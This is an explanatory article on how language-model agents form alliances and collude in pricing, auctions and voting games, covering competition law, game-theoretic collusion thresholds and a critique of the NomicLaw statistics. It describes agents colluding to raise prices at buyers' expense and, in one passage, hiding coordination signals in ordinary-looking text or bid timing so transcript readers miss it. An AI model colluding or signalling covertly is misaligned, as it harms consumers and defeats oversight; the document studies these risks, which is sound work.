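# Alliances and Collusion Among Language-Model Agents in Negotiation

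## What alliance, collusion and persuasion mean among language-model agents

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a role, a goal and a set of actions and lets it act over several turns. Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that firms increasingly leave pricing to software, and that developers increasingly build that software on language models. When several firms do this, their agents set prices against each other or bargain over contracts. The agents may compete, or some may side with one another at the expense of the rest. Economists and computer scientists study which of these happens by placing agents in small artificial markets, committees and games and recording every move.

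*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. This loop distinguishes an agent from a model that only answers a question. The model only produces text. Software around it turns that text into actions, such as a bid or a vote, and feeds the outcome back to the model as more text.

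### How researchers build an experiment

Lee's market of four firms, each run by one agent, is a fairly typical design. Lee tells each agent that it is the pricing manager of, say, Firm A and that it should maximise the firm's cumulative profit over the long run. Lee also tells it that each unit costs 1.00, that prices must lie between 0.00 and 5.00, and that the game will last an unknown number of rounds. Each round, the agent receives a table of the last 20 rounds, with all four prices and its own sales and profit. It replies with a price, a plan of at most 40 words for the next round and an "insight" of at most 40 words about what it has learned. The software then works out each firm's sales from the four prices, adds a row to the table and starts the next round. The game lasts 200 rounds. The agent's only record of earlier rounds is the table, the plan and the insight.

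Lee never mentions undercutting, coordination or rivals' strategies in the prompt, so any coordination has to come from the agents.

Lee's agents cannot talk, but agents in many other studies can. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five agents sell metal to five others over 30 rounds, and let each seller send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions did not suggest fixing prices, but Agrawal and colleagues expected the channel alone to nudge capable models toward it. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *NomicLaw*, used votes instead of prices. Their agents read a legal dilemma, and in each of five rounds they each proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, possibly their own. A winning proposal earned 10 points and a tied or undecided vote earned 5, and every agent saw all earlier proposals, arguments,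 votes and scores.

Hota and Jokinen also used both uniform groups, in which all the agents run on the same model (five copies), and mixed groups, in which the agents run on different models (ten).

### Three agents and a shared bill

Suppose three firms share a warehouse and must divide a $900 bill every month. Agents A, B and C each act for one firm. They propose divisions and vote, and a division passes with two of the three votes. An equal division costs each firm $300, but A and B can vote together for a division in which their firms pay $200 each and C's firm pays $500.

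If A and B vote together, they are a coalition, a subset of the parties who act together to secure an outcome. If they keep voting together in the months that follow without a binding agreement, the coalition has become an alliance. C can try to break it by offering A, for example, a division of $100 for A and $400 each for B and C, which suits both A and C better than the arrangement between A and B. Game theory studies when an alliance can survive such offers.

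All this requires at least three agents, because two agents have no one else in the negotiation to combine against. This is one reason the subject is young. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that researchers had studied language models extensively in two-player games but had hardly studied coalition formation.

Collusion is coordination that benefits those who take part and harms someone outside the group. A and B each save $100 compared with the equal division and C pays $200 more, so their alliance is collusion. They could have reached it in two ways, and C loses the same amount in both. In explicit collusion, the parties make the arrangement in messages. For example, A writes to B, "Back my division this month and I'll back yours next month." In tacit coordination, also called implicit coordination, the parties respond to what they see each other do, without sending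 messages about it. For example, in January A proposes charging C $500, and B votes for it because it saves B money. In February B proposes the same division, and A supports it after having seen January's votes.

Researchers draw the line between tacit and explicit collusion in different places. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that the usual distinction depends on whether the colluding parties communicate, and warns that it may break down for agents whose communication looks very different from ours. Agrawal and colleagues count it as tacit collusion when a seller lowers its asking price by one cent to signal that it wants to cooperate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "tacit collusion" for coordination that arises without any instruction or central contract, even though its sellers may broadcast messages to one another. If those messages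 settle the price, the collusion is explicit in the sense used for the warehouse. Reid and colleagues describe another variant, in which agents hide signals in ordinary-looking text or in the timing and size of their bids. This is also explicit collusion because the agents are communicating, although someone reading the transcript could easily mistake it for tacit collusion.

### Why harm to an outsider matters

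People often want agents to coordinate. Suppose A and B agree to pay early and earn a discount that the supplier offers, which brings the bill down to $840. Each firm now pays $280. A and B coordinated as closely as before, perhaps in the same private messages, but C is better off. Whether coordination counts as collusion depends on who pays for the gain, and here C does not.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, turn this into something a researcher can measure. They let two of four agents acquire a secret tool, either a private channel or a set of strategic hints. Write U for what an agent earns in the ordinary game and U′ for what it earns once the pair has the tool. Collusion then means

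U′ > U for both members of the pair, and U′ < U for the agents outside it.

The definition needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether an outcome counts as harm. C's $500 share is a harm if the fair share is $300, but not if the meters show that C used five-ninths of the electricity, because A and B have then only voted to make C pay for what it used. Zeng and Rudzicz compare play with the tool against play without it. In market studies, the usual baseline is the price that competition would produce, and any higher price is called supracompetitive. In the metal auction of Agrawal and colleagues, for instance, sellers value each lot at $80 and buyers at $100, so the competitive price is the midpoint, $90.

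Collusion is harder to identify in voting games. In *NomicLaw*, an agent whose proposal loses misses out on the points no matter which other agent wins. Votes in such a game can reveal alliances, but they are weak evidence of collusion.

The outsider need not take part in the negotiation. When every seller in a market colludes, the outsiders are the buyers, who pay higher prices. In many simulations the buyers are just a formula that converts prices into sales, though Agrawal and colleagues use agents as buyers too. Reid and colleagues point out that in real deployments, the organisation running a colluding agent typically gains from the collusion, which harms consumers and the integrity of the market. That organisation therefore has the least reason to look for collusion, even though it is best placed to notice it.

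Many definitions also require secrecy, including the one Agrawal and colleagues use. The warehouse example suggests that secrecy is not essential, since C can read the whole record of votes and still pay $500. Intent is an even worse test, because it is hard to say what it would mean for a simple trading program to intend anything. Reid and colleagues use words such as "negotiate" and "collude" to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without claiming human-like understanding, and that seems the safest way to read the whole literature.

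### Agreement and parallel conduct in competition law

Competition authorities consider how firms came to charge similar prices, as well as the prices themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission defines price fixing as an agreement among competitors to raise, lower, maintain or stabilise prices, whether written, verbal or inferred from conduct. People who knowingly enter such an agreement risk up to ten years in prison. Petrol stations that all raise their prices by the same amount on the same day may be reacting to the same rise in the cost of crude oil. But if evidence emerges that the operators discussed the increase and agreed on a common plan, they may have broken the law. A firm is allowed to match a competitor's prices deliberately if it decides to do so on its own.

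The law tolerates parallel prices even when customers pay more, partly because of how markets with few sellers work. The FTC (1999) explained that a seller in such a market is less likely to cut its price because it expects rivals to match the cut, which would wipe out the gain. Sellers can therefore avoid vigorous price competition without any illegal agreement. A court could forbid this only by ordering firms to ignore what they can see their rivals doing.

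European law draws a similar line but defines coordination somewhat more broadly. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission explains that Article 101, the EU treaty's rule against restrictive agreements, applies only where competitors coordinate. They can do so through an agreement, which requires a "concurrence of wills", or through a decision by an association of firms. They can also engage in a "concerted practice", knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching an agreement. According to Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's Guidance on Information Exchange*, firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' conduct but may not coordinate through direct or indirect contact.

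Explicit collusion among pricing agents resembles conduct the law already forbids, while tacit coordination resembles parallel conduct, which the law mostly allows even when buyers lose just as much. Lee notes that legal scholars are still asking whether existing law can cover collusion by autonomous agents, and who should be liable when no human intended to collude.

### Two ways to argue, and two meanings of "framing"

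In the warehouse example, A needs B's vote. A might write, "Under my division you pay $200. Under an equal one you pay $300." This is cost-benefit framing, which presents a proposal in terms of what the listener stands to gain or lose. Or A might write, "You and I look after this building, and people who look after a place shouldn't have to carry those who don't." This is a shared-value appeal, which argues that the proposal serves a principle or identity the parties have in common. Both arguments support the same division, and C pays $500 under either, so fair-sounding language is not evidence of a fair outcome. C can respond with a shared-value appeal, such as "equal partners pay equal shares", or with cost-benefit framing, such as the offer of $100 to A.

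Counting such arguments requires sorting them into categories. Hota and Jokinen assigned each text one of ten legal themes, including "solidarity / common good" (for example, "protects future generations") and "utility / welfare" ("reduces cost"). These themes only loosely match the two kinds of argument, shared-value appeals and cost-benefit framing. Fairness has its own theme, but an appeal to fairness is often also a shared-value appeal. The utility theme includes the greatest good for most people, whereas cost-benefit framing concerns what the listener gets.

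In this literature, "framing" can also mean how an experimenter describes an option to a model. Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents the same secret tools in six different wordings to test whether the description affected their choices. The baseline wording described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, while a neutral one left out the unfairness. Such a test gives no direct evidence about how well agents persuade each other.

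### What researchers record

Studies draw on four kinds of record:

- Votes and other actions reveal who sided with whom, and for how long.
- Payoffs reveal who gained and who bore the cost.
- Public messages reveal whether the agents arranged the outcome in words, and with what arguments.
- Private working, which is text that an agent writes before it acts and that the other agents cannot see, reveals the reasons the model gives for a move.

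One record is rarely enough to establish collusion. C's $500 bill could have resulted from a deal between A and B, tacit coordination, or one careless vote. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tracked asking prices, the spread between them, trade prices and profits. They also had a second model score each seller's private reasoning for coordination on a scale from 1 to 4. They excluded the messages from that score to see how much collusive intent the reasoning alone would reveal.

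Private working is the most tempting of these records to rely on, and it needs the most care. Lee treats the agents' plans and insights only as description, citing earlier research which found that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced its action. For example, an agent may write "I will hold my price to avoid a price war" when something else caused it to hold its price.

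### Reasoning models, and the age of the evidence

A reasoning model writes private working before its answer, or is run with that mode switched on, while a non-reasoning model answers directly or is run with the mode switched off. A comparison of the two can therefore be between different models or between two settings of one model, and the second isolates the effect of reasoning much better. Hota and Jokinen's pool of ten models included DeepSeek-R1 and Phi4-Reasoning alongside Llama2 and the plain Phi4. These models also differ in architecture and training, so a gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama2 may have nothing to do with reasoning.

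Some models don't allow reasoning to be turned off completely. Of Lee's four models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek Flash can run with reasoning off, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano have graded levels, the lowest of which is "minimal" rather than zero. Lee put all four at their lowest setting, and they still wrote their 40-word plans because the prompt asked for them. This further blurs the contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models, since an experimenter can get a non-reasoning model to write out its working just by asking.

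Most of the experiments used models older or weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Agrawal and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from the first half of 2025. Lee used models available in September 2026 but deliberately chose the cheapest tier from each provider. Zeng and Rudzicz used mainly older models, with a few newer ones, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, for part of their tests. Stronger models might coordinate more skilfully or refuse more often, and results from weaker models can't show which.

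## What game theory predicts

Game theory predicts what parties would do if each pursued its own payoff and expected the others to do the same. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Language-model agents may not behave this way, and people often don't either, but the predictions give experimenters a definite baseline to compare behaviour with.

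Cooperative game theory assumes that groups can make enforceable agreements, and it is used to work out what each group could secure for itself. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) point out in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves out many details of how the parties negotiate. Non-cooperative game theory models the offers and votes, and assumes that a party keeps a promise only when doing so is in its interest. Agents in most experiments cannot make binding agreements, so the cooperative results are best read as a guide to their bargaining power and the non-cooperative results as a guide to which deals should last.

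### Dividing a dollar by majority vote

In a simpler case than the warehouse bill, A, B and C divide one dollar, and any two of them can impose a division. Any pair can so take the whole dollar, while a party acting alone cannot guarantee itself anything.

The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away. If A, B and C get shares a, b and c, then A and B have no reason to break away only if a + b is at least 1, and the same goes for a + c and b + c. Adding the three conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least 3/2. There is only one dollar, so the core is empty, and some pair can do better than any given division. From an equal split, A and B can move to 50 cents each. C, who now has nothing, can offer B 60 cents and keep 40. A can then offer C 50 cents and keep 50, and the offers can go on forever.

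The Shapley value measures how much each party's position is worth. If parties join a coalition one at a time, a party's value is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival gives the coalition a majority. With three equal parties there are six orders, and the second to arrive always completes the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The value measures fair shares or average power, and any single agreement can differ considerably from it.

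Bargaining power in this sense can differ sharply from the number of votes a party holds. Bachrach and colleagues describe a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, with 50 needed to govern. Any two parties can govern together, so the Shapley value is again 1/3 each. A rival theory, Gamson's law, treats a party's votes as its bargaining power. In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005) tested both theories on people and concluded that Gamson's law was the worse predictor. Bachrach and colleagues trained artificial agents to form teams by trial and error, and the agents' shares came close to the Shapley value. A language model that reads the seat counts in a prompt has not had that practice, and might assume that a party with more seats has more bargaining power.

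### Who makes the offer

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of such a vote in 1989. Baranski and Morton (2020) describe its rules in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*. A random draw, with equal chances for all, picks one party to propose a division. The parties vote, and a majority passes the proposal. If it fails, another draw picks the next proposer, but the delay makes any share worth less to every party. The discount factor d, a number from 0 to 1, is the value to a party of a share received next round relative to the same share received in this one.

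The solution works backwards from what happens if a proposal fails. The parties are in identical positions before a draw, so each can expect 1/3 of a dollar from a new round, which is worth d/3 in the current round. A party will therefore accept any offer of at least d/3. The proposer needs one other vote, so it offers one party d/3, offers the other nothing and keeps 1 − d/3. If the parties are perfectly patient (d = 1), the proposer gets 67 cents and the partner 33. If d is 0.6, the partner accepts 20 cents and the proposer keeps 80.

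With n parties, where n is odd, the proposer needs (n − 1)/2 partners at d/n each and keeps

1 − (d/n) × (n − 1)/2.

In a committee of five with d = 0.8, for example, two partners get 16 cents each and the proposer keeps 68.

The model therefore predicts minimal winning coalitions, which have just enough members to pass a proposal. An extra member would cost money without helping the proposal pass. The model also predicts that coalitions won't last, because a new proposer has no reason to prefer last round's partners to anyone else.

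That second prediction depends on Baron and Ferejohn's assumption that strategies ignore the history of play, so nobody rewards a loyal partner or punishes a disloyal one. They got a unique answer by making this assumption. Baranski and Morton note that without it, any division can be an equilibrium if the parties are patient enough.

Without this assumption, an alliance can survive. Suppose there is a new dollar every month, A and B always split it evenly, and C offers A 67 cents to switch sides. If A accepts, the alliance ends, and each party can then expect only a third of a dollar a month. A gains about 1/6 of a dollar now and loses 1/6 in every later month. If d is A's discount factor, the value today of a dollar received next month, those losses are worth (1/6)(d + d² + d³ + …), or (1/6) × d/(1 − d), today. A should therefore stay loyal if d is at least 0.5. If C offers the whole dollar,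 A gains 1/2 now, and loyalty requires a d of at least 0.75. So alliances should be minimal, and unstable unless the parties remember the past and care a good deal about the future.

### Small coalitions and equal splits among people

Baranski and Morton pooled data from experiments on the Baron-Ferejohn game through 2018 and found that people follow some of the theory's predictions fairly well. Minimal winning coalitions were the most common outcome, proposers demanded more than their partners, and most groups agreed without delay. But proposers took much less than the formula allows. The formula also implies that the proposer's share should fall as the discount factor rises, but in the working paper it barely changed.

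After a proposal failed, people who had disliked their share retaliated against the proposer, and to some extent against anyone who had voted for it. Baranski and Morton suggest that this may explain the modest demands, since a proposer who expects retaliation has a reason to ask for less.

Proposers may also make modest demands because the game is hard to think through. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three players divide a dollar over three rounds, with no discounting. They know that Alice proposes first, then Bob, then Carol. If all three proposals fail, they get default payoffs of 20 cents for Alice, 30 for Bob and 40 for Carol. In the last round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents and keep 80. Bob knows this, so in the second round he would also buy Alice's vote for 20 cents,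 and Carol would get nothing. Carol therefore has nothing to lose in the first round, even though her default payoff is the highest, and Alice can win her vote while keeping the entire dollar.

Agranov and colleagues had students play games of one, two and three rounds. At Caltech, 86% of proposals in one-round games were for minimal winning coalitions, and only 9% of those split the money about equally between the partners. Proposers kept 77% of the money on average. In three-round games with a theoretically weak partner, 77% of proposals were still for minimal coalitions. But when proposers chose the weak partner, they kept just over half, and 62% of those offers were equal splits. Students at the University of California, Irvine, who had lower average maths scores, moved towards equal splits sooner.

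Agranov and colleagues also found that voters in the harder games began to reject unequal offers, so a proposer who offered an equal split was often close to making the best offer available. Equal splits among language-model agents are therefore hard to interpret. They could come from a preference for fairness, difficulty in working out who is weak, or a sensible guess about what others will accept.

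### When low bids last

Collusion in a market takes money from someone outside the group, whereas bargaining over a dollar only redistributes money within it. As with bargaining, game theory gives a condition for when collusion should last.

Suppose two agents bid each month for server time worth 100. Each agent gets a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid, whatever share it gets. (Researchers have also had language models play a game of this kind.) If one agent bids x and the other bids y, the first earns

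100x/(x + y) − x.

The first agent should raise its bid until one more unit gains it only one more unit of server time. That happens when 100y/(x + y)² = 1, which gives a best bid of 10√y − y. In equilibrium each bid is the best reply to the other, so each agent bids 25, gets half the server time and earns 25.

Both agents would do better by bidding less. If each bids 1, each still gets half the server time and earns 49. This is collusion at the seller's expense, since the seller collects 2 instead of 50. But each agent has an incentive to cheat, because the best reply to a bid of 1 is a bid of 9, which wins nine-tenths of the server time and earns 90 − 9 = 81.

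In a single round, that temptation destroys the arrangement. If the game continues, the agents can use permanent reversion, which economists call a grim trigger. Each bids 1 as long as both have always done so, and if either ever departs from it, both bid 25 forever. An agent that cheats gains 81 − 49 = 32 now and loses 49 − 25 = 24 in every later round. Collusion therefore holds if 24 × d/(1 − d) is at least 32, which rearranges to

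d ≥ (81 − 49)/(81 − 25) ≈ 0.57.

Impatient agents can't sustain this, because at a discount factor of 0.5 the later losses are worth 24 today, less than the 32 gained by cheating. They could still collude at a higher bid. If both bid 3, each earns 47, the best deviation earns about 68, and the discount factor needed to sustain collusion falls to 0.49. *Collusion in Large Contests* (Brookins and Jindapon, 2024) makes the general point that for any bid below the equilibrium, some discount factor will sustain it. As patience falls, bids should therefore rise well before collusion disappears.

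A bid of 0, the lowest possible, is harder to sustain than a bid of 1. If both bid 0 and share the server time equally, each earns 50, but either one can bid 1, take all the server time and earn 99. This raises the threshold to 0.66.

Adding bidders makes collusion harder, because each colluder's share shrinks and a bidder who cheats can take the shares of more rivals. The table shows the same calculation for larger groups, with everyone bidding 1 when they collude.

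| Bidders | Each earns in equilibrium | Each earns in collusion | A cheat earns | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 49 | 81 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 32.3 | 73.7 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 24 | 68.4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 49 | 0.83 |

An experimenter can create a discount factor by ending the game at random. If the chance of another round is always d, a player who cares only about total earnings should treat d as the discount factor, and the game lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average. In *Indefinitely Repeated Contests*, Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2018) did this with pairs of people competing for a prize of 120. They set d at 0.5 in some games and 0.8 in others, below and above the threshold of about 0.66 for colluding on bids of zero. According to the published version of their study, people bid less when they expected a longer game, though the effect weakened as they gained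 experience.

Collusion should collapse when agents know which round is last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both agents cheat then. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Brookins and colleagues did find more cooperation when people didn't know the length of the game than when they played a fixed number of rounds.

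Above the threshold, collusion is possible but not guaranteed, because bidding 25 in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. People often end up in the less profitable equilibrium. *Facing the Grim Truth* notes that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players can each cooperate or defect, a significant proportion of people always defect, even when the game is likely enough to continue that cooperation is worthwhile.

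### Cheap talk and focal points

If it is an equilibrium for both agents to bid 1 and also for both to bid 25, they need some way to arrive at the same one, such as talking. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines cheap talk as communication that costs nothing and binds nobody but can influence the outcome, even among perfectly rational agents.

Whether a rational listener should believe cheap talk depends on the speaker's incentives. Suppose one bidder writes, "Let's both bid 1 from now on." The sender has good reason to do as it says if the game is likely to go on for long enough and it expects its rival to go along. In a one-round game, the sender would like its rival to bid 1 whatever it plans to bid itself, so the rival learns nothing from the message about the sender's bid.

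Talk can also change how a coalition divides its gains. Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in Multilateral Bargaining*, let committee members exchange messages before anyone made a proposal. Proposers then took a significantly larger share. They learned from the messages how little a partner would accept, and potential partners competed for a place in the coalition by asking for less. According to *Communication in bargaining games*, talk brought proposers' shares nearly up to the theoretical level. In the warehouse, a private channel could therefore help A and hurt its ally B as well as C.

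Agents that can't talk may still find a focal point, a choice that stands out to everyone. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 without conferring might both try 1, 50 or 100, though nothing in the rules favours these numbers. In the bidding game, 1 stands out as the smallest bid above zero. An equal split stands out when parties divide money, and a round number or last month's price stands out when sellers set prices.

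A focal point works only if the parties find the same choice obvious. Agents that run on the same model might be unusually good at finding one, since they learned from the same text and tend to respond to a prompt in similar ways. Groups of such agents could therefore coordinate more easily than mixed groups. But matching choices are weak evidence of collusion, because two copies of a model may pick the same number without either taking the other into account.

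### Choosing a group

A hedonic game models situations in which parties have no shares to bargain over and can only choose whom to work with. Each party cares only about who is in its own group, and an outcome divides all the parties into separate groups. The outcome is Nash-stable if no single party would rather move to another group or be alone.

A Nash-stable group can still break up if several members leave together. In the dollar example, if any winning group must split the money equally, a group of all three is Nash-stable, because anyone who leaves alone goes from 33 cents to nothing. But A and B could leave together and get 50 cents each. No set of parties could then regroup in a way that makes all its members better off. This outcome still isn't Nash-stable, because C would like to join A and B, and the definition ignores whether they would let C in. *The Deterministic Horizon (2026)*,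 which also models language-model coalitions as a hedonic game, includes the same caveat that a subgroup may still profit by leaving a Nash-stable grouping.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* applies hedonic games to agents that team up to answer questions. Each agent has a score from 0 to 1 for mathematics, facts and logic. A group's value is the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members share this value equally.

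A Nash-stable grouping may not exist in such a game. In one example from the paper, a strong agent has a skill of 1 and a weak one has a skill of 0.4. The strong agent earns 0.85 alone and the weak one earns 0.25, but each earns about 0.32 if they work together. The weak agent therefore always wants to join the strong one, and the strong one always wants to leave, so neither arrangement is stable.

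The paper proves that a stable grouping exists under four assumptions:

- For any agent, two groups are either equally valuable or differ in value by at least some fixed gap.
- Whenever an agent gains by moving, the total value of all the groups also rises.
- Adding an agent that is at least as good at every skill as another is worth at least as much to any group.
- Agents reliably choose the better group once the difference exceeds a margin of error, and that margin is less than half the gap.

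Each move then raises the total value, which can't rise forever, so the moves eventually stop. But the tested models were far from precise enough for this to apply. Their margins of error ranged from 0.14 to 0.22, while the researchers put half the gap at about 0.04. Even 0.04 looks too high, because by the paper's own scores, one GPT-4 agent's share changes by only about 0.003 when it swaps its GPT-4 partner for a Claude-3 one.

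The researchers therefore offer a second, probabilistic guarantee. It depends on consistency, which is how often an agent gives the same answer when asked again to compare the same two groups. Their agents faced about five close comparisons (consistency 0.86) and ten easy ones (0.98). The researchers also estimated that consistent agents reached a stable grouping 90% of the time. Multiplying these gives a minimum stability rate of 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 35%. However, the 90% came from the experiment. Theory alone gives 0.38 for that factor, which lowers the minimum to about 15%.

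The test used six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude-3 Opus and Llama-3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, the agents considered whether to stay or move, and one could move. A run ended when no agent wanted to move, and counted as unstable if any still did after 30 rounds. Each of six conditions had 400 runs. When agents were simply asked for their preference, 41.8% of runs ended in a Nash-stable grouping. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and the paper's own method, Coalition-of-Thought, raised it to 73.2%. This method has each agent compare the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each group's performance, consider coordination costs and then state a preference.

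Uniform groups of Claude-3 agents (81.2%) and GPT-4 agents (78.5%) were more stable than the mixed group, while uniform Llama-3 groups were less stable (62.3%). The mixed group answered more questions correctly than any uniform group. Stability fell as groups grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

These figures only show how often agents said they were content with their group, because the researchers checked stability by asking agents whether they wanted to move. By the paper's formula and scores, each agent's payoff is between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, less than 0.20 in any pair, and lower still in larger groups. The only grouping that no agent could gain by leaving is therefore all six agents on their own. The agents formed 2.8 groups on average, so in many of the stable outcomes, agents must have said they preferred a group that gave them a lower payoff.

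The researchers conclude that consistency matters more for stability than good judgement, but their data can't clearly separate the two, because agents judged groups better in the same conditions in which they were more consistent. The model also assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully, which a party planning to exploit the others might not do.

### Predictions that experiments can check

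Votes show directly whether winning coalitions are minimal and how much the proposer keeps. They can also show whether a coalition has become an alliance, but only when compared with a baseline. If three parties play the Baron-Ferejohn game and the proposer picks a partner at random, the pair that wins one round will also win the next a third of the time. An alliance should raise that rate, but so would a habit of choosing whichever party comes first in the prompt, so an experimenter should shuffle the names and their order between games.

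Testing the Shapley value requires many games in which the parties swap roles, because it describes an average. The empty core is even harder to test because it implies that some pair could always do better, which is consistent with every possible division.

A sharper prediction is that agents can sustain collusion only if the chance of another round is above the collusion threshold. An experimenter can test this by telling agents that chance, setting it above the threshold in some games and below it in others, and seeing whether bids change. The test doesn't work if the experimenter tells agents only that the game will last an unknown number of rounds, as in Lee's prompt, because there is no stated discount factor to compare with the threshold. A more direct test of whether the threat of punishment keeps bids low is to have a scripted bidder cheat once and see whether the others raise their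 bids. If they don't, that threat can't be what was keeping bids low.

The experiment's design also needs to account for memory. An agent can usually respond only to what the software puts in its prompt, unlike a person, who may hold a grudge after losing a vote. If the prompt leaves out who made each proposal and how each agent voted, an agent can't reward an ally or punish a traitor. Short-lived coalitions would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it has the full record.

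## Experiments with votes and multi-party deals

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen's law-making game, agents see the full record of play, so they can reward allies and punish traitors. Hota and Jokinen conclude that the agents spontaneously formed alliances and betrayed trust, but the votes support a much weaker conclusion.

### What the rules of NomicLaw reward

The game is a simplified version of Nomic, in which players make moves by changing the rules. Hota and Jokinen wrote four dilemmas about regulating AI, including one about a self-driving car that crashes and one about a symphony composed by AI. They used ten open models: DeepSeek-R1, Llama2, Llama3, Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3, Granite3.3, Phi4, Phi4-Reasoning and Phi4-Mini-Reasoning. For each model, a uniform group of five copies played each dilemma once, for a total of 40 games. A mixed group of all ten models played each dilemma six times,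 for another 24 games. Each game lasted five rounds, and agents kept no memory of earlier games.

The agents had no stake in the dilemmas beyond the points. They got 10 for a winning rule and 5 each for a tie, which gives them little reason to form an alliance. If all five agents vote for themselves, they tie and get 5 points each, or 25 in total, compared with only 10 in a round with a winner. If A switches its vote to B, B wins with two votes and A gets nothing, so all five voting for themselves is a Nash equilibrium. A and B could vote together and take turns winning while the other three vote for themselves, but each would average 5 points a round, the same as in a tie.

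Votes for other agents' rules are therefore hard to explain as a way of earning points. The model may simply have voted for the rule it thought was best.

### The four measures, worked by hand

Hota and Jokinen calculate several figures from the votes. Four of them bear on alliances:

- The self-vote rate is the share of rounds in which an agent votes for its own rule.
- The reciprocity index is the share of opportunities to return a vote from the previous round that the agent takes.
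- The coalition switch rate is how often, from one round to the next, an agent joins or leaves the winning bloc (the agents that voted for the winning rule).
- Bloc stability is the share of rounds an agent spends in the winning bloc, counting from the round in which it first joins.

Here is an invented record for agent A in a group of five.

| Round | Who else voted for A | A voted for | Winner | A in the winning bloc? |
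|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | B | Yes |
| 2 | D | C | D | No |
| 3 | E | B | B | Yes |
| 4 | B | E | E | Yes |
| 5 | Nobody | A | C | No |

A voted for itself in one round of five, so its self-vote rate is 0.2. Of the four votes it could return, it returned C's in round 2 and E's in round 4 but not D's or B's, so its reciprocity index is 0.5. It left the winning bloc in rounds 2 and 5 and rejoined in round 3, making three of four possible switches (0.75). It spent three of the five rounds in the bloc, so its bloc stability is 0.6.

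Neither bloc stability nor the switching measure tracks whether an agent stays with the same partners. Agent A counts as staying in the bloc from round 3 to round 4, although it backed B in one round and E in the other. An agent that always voted for the most popular rule would have perfect bloc stability and no switches, even if it had no lasting ally.

### Comparing the results with chance

The reciprocity index averaged 0.45 in uniform groups and 0.16 in the mixed group. Hota and Jokinen infer that agents running on the same model trade votes more. But the uniform groups had five members and the mixed group had ten, so an agent that picks a rule at random will return any given vote one time in five in the uniform groups and one time in ten in the mixed group. The difference in group size also affects other measures in the paper.

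| Measure | Uniform groups of five | Expected by chance | Mixed group of ten | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity index | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Same vote as in the previous round | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| An opening proposer's rule prevails | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Edge density | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Edge density is the number of votes cast divided by the number of possible directed links between agents. Each of n agents casts one vote, and there are n(n − 1) possible links, so the density is always 1/(n − 1), which is 0.25 for five agents and 0.11 for ten. The reported standard deviations are therefore zero. Hota and Jokinen take the higher density in uniform groups as a sign of denser endorsement, but it depends only on the number of agents, not on how they vote.

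Relative to chance, the gap in reciprocity between the uniform groups and the mixed group is much smaller than it first appears, but it doesn't vanish. The index is 2.25 times the chance rate in uniform groups and 1.6 times in the mixed group. Hota and Jokinen don't specify whether self-votes count. If self-votes do count, an agent that always votes for itself appears to return its own vote every time. The edge densities suggest that self-votes were counted, at least there, because leaving them out would have pushed the figures below 1/(n − 1). Self-voting was much more common in some uniform groups, so it could account for much of the remaining gap.

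Agents in uniform groups also repeated their previous vote more often, but both figures are about 2.8 times the chance rate.

The coalition switch rate was 0.36 in uniform groups and 0.39 in the mixed group, and bloc stability was 0.53 and 0.55, respectively. Both differences are much smaller than the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.33. Hota and Jokinen write that mixing models increased coalition turnover while blocs in uniform groups remained stable, but stability was slightly higher in the mixed group.

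Agents with no loyalty or memory could have produced both pairs of figures. Suppose an agent has a 27% chance of being in the winning bloc in each round, regardless of what happened before. It will then switch into or out of the bloc 2 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 39% of the time. If it joins at least once in five rounds, its bloc stability will average about 0.53. A 24% chance gives a switching rate of 36% and a stability of 0.52, close to the figures for uniform groups.

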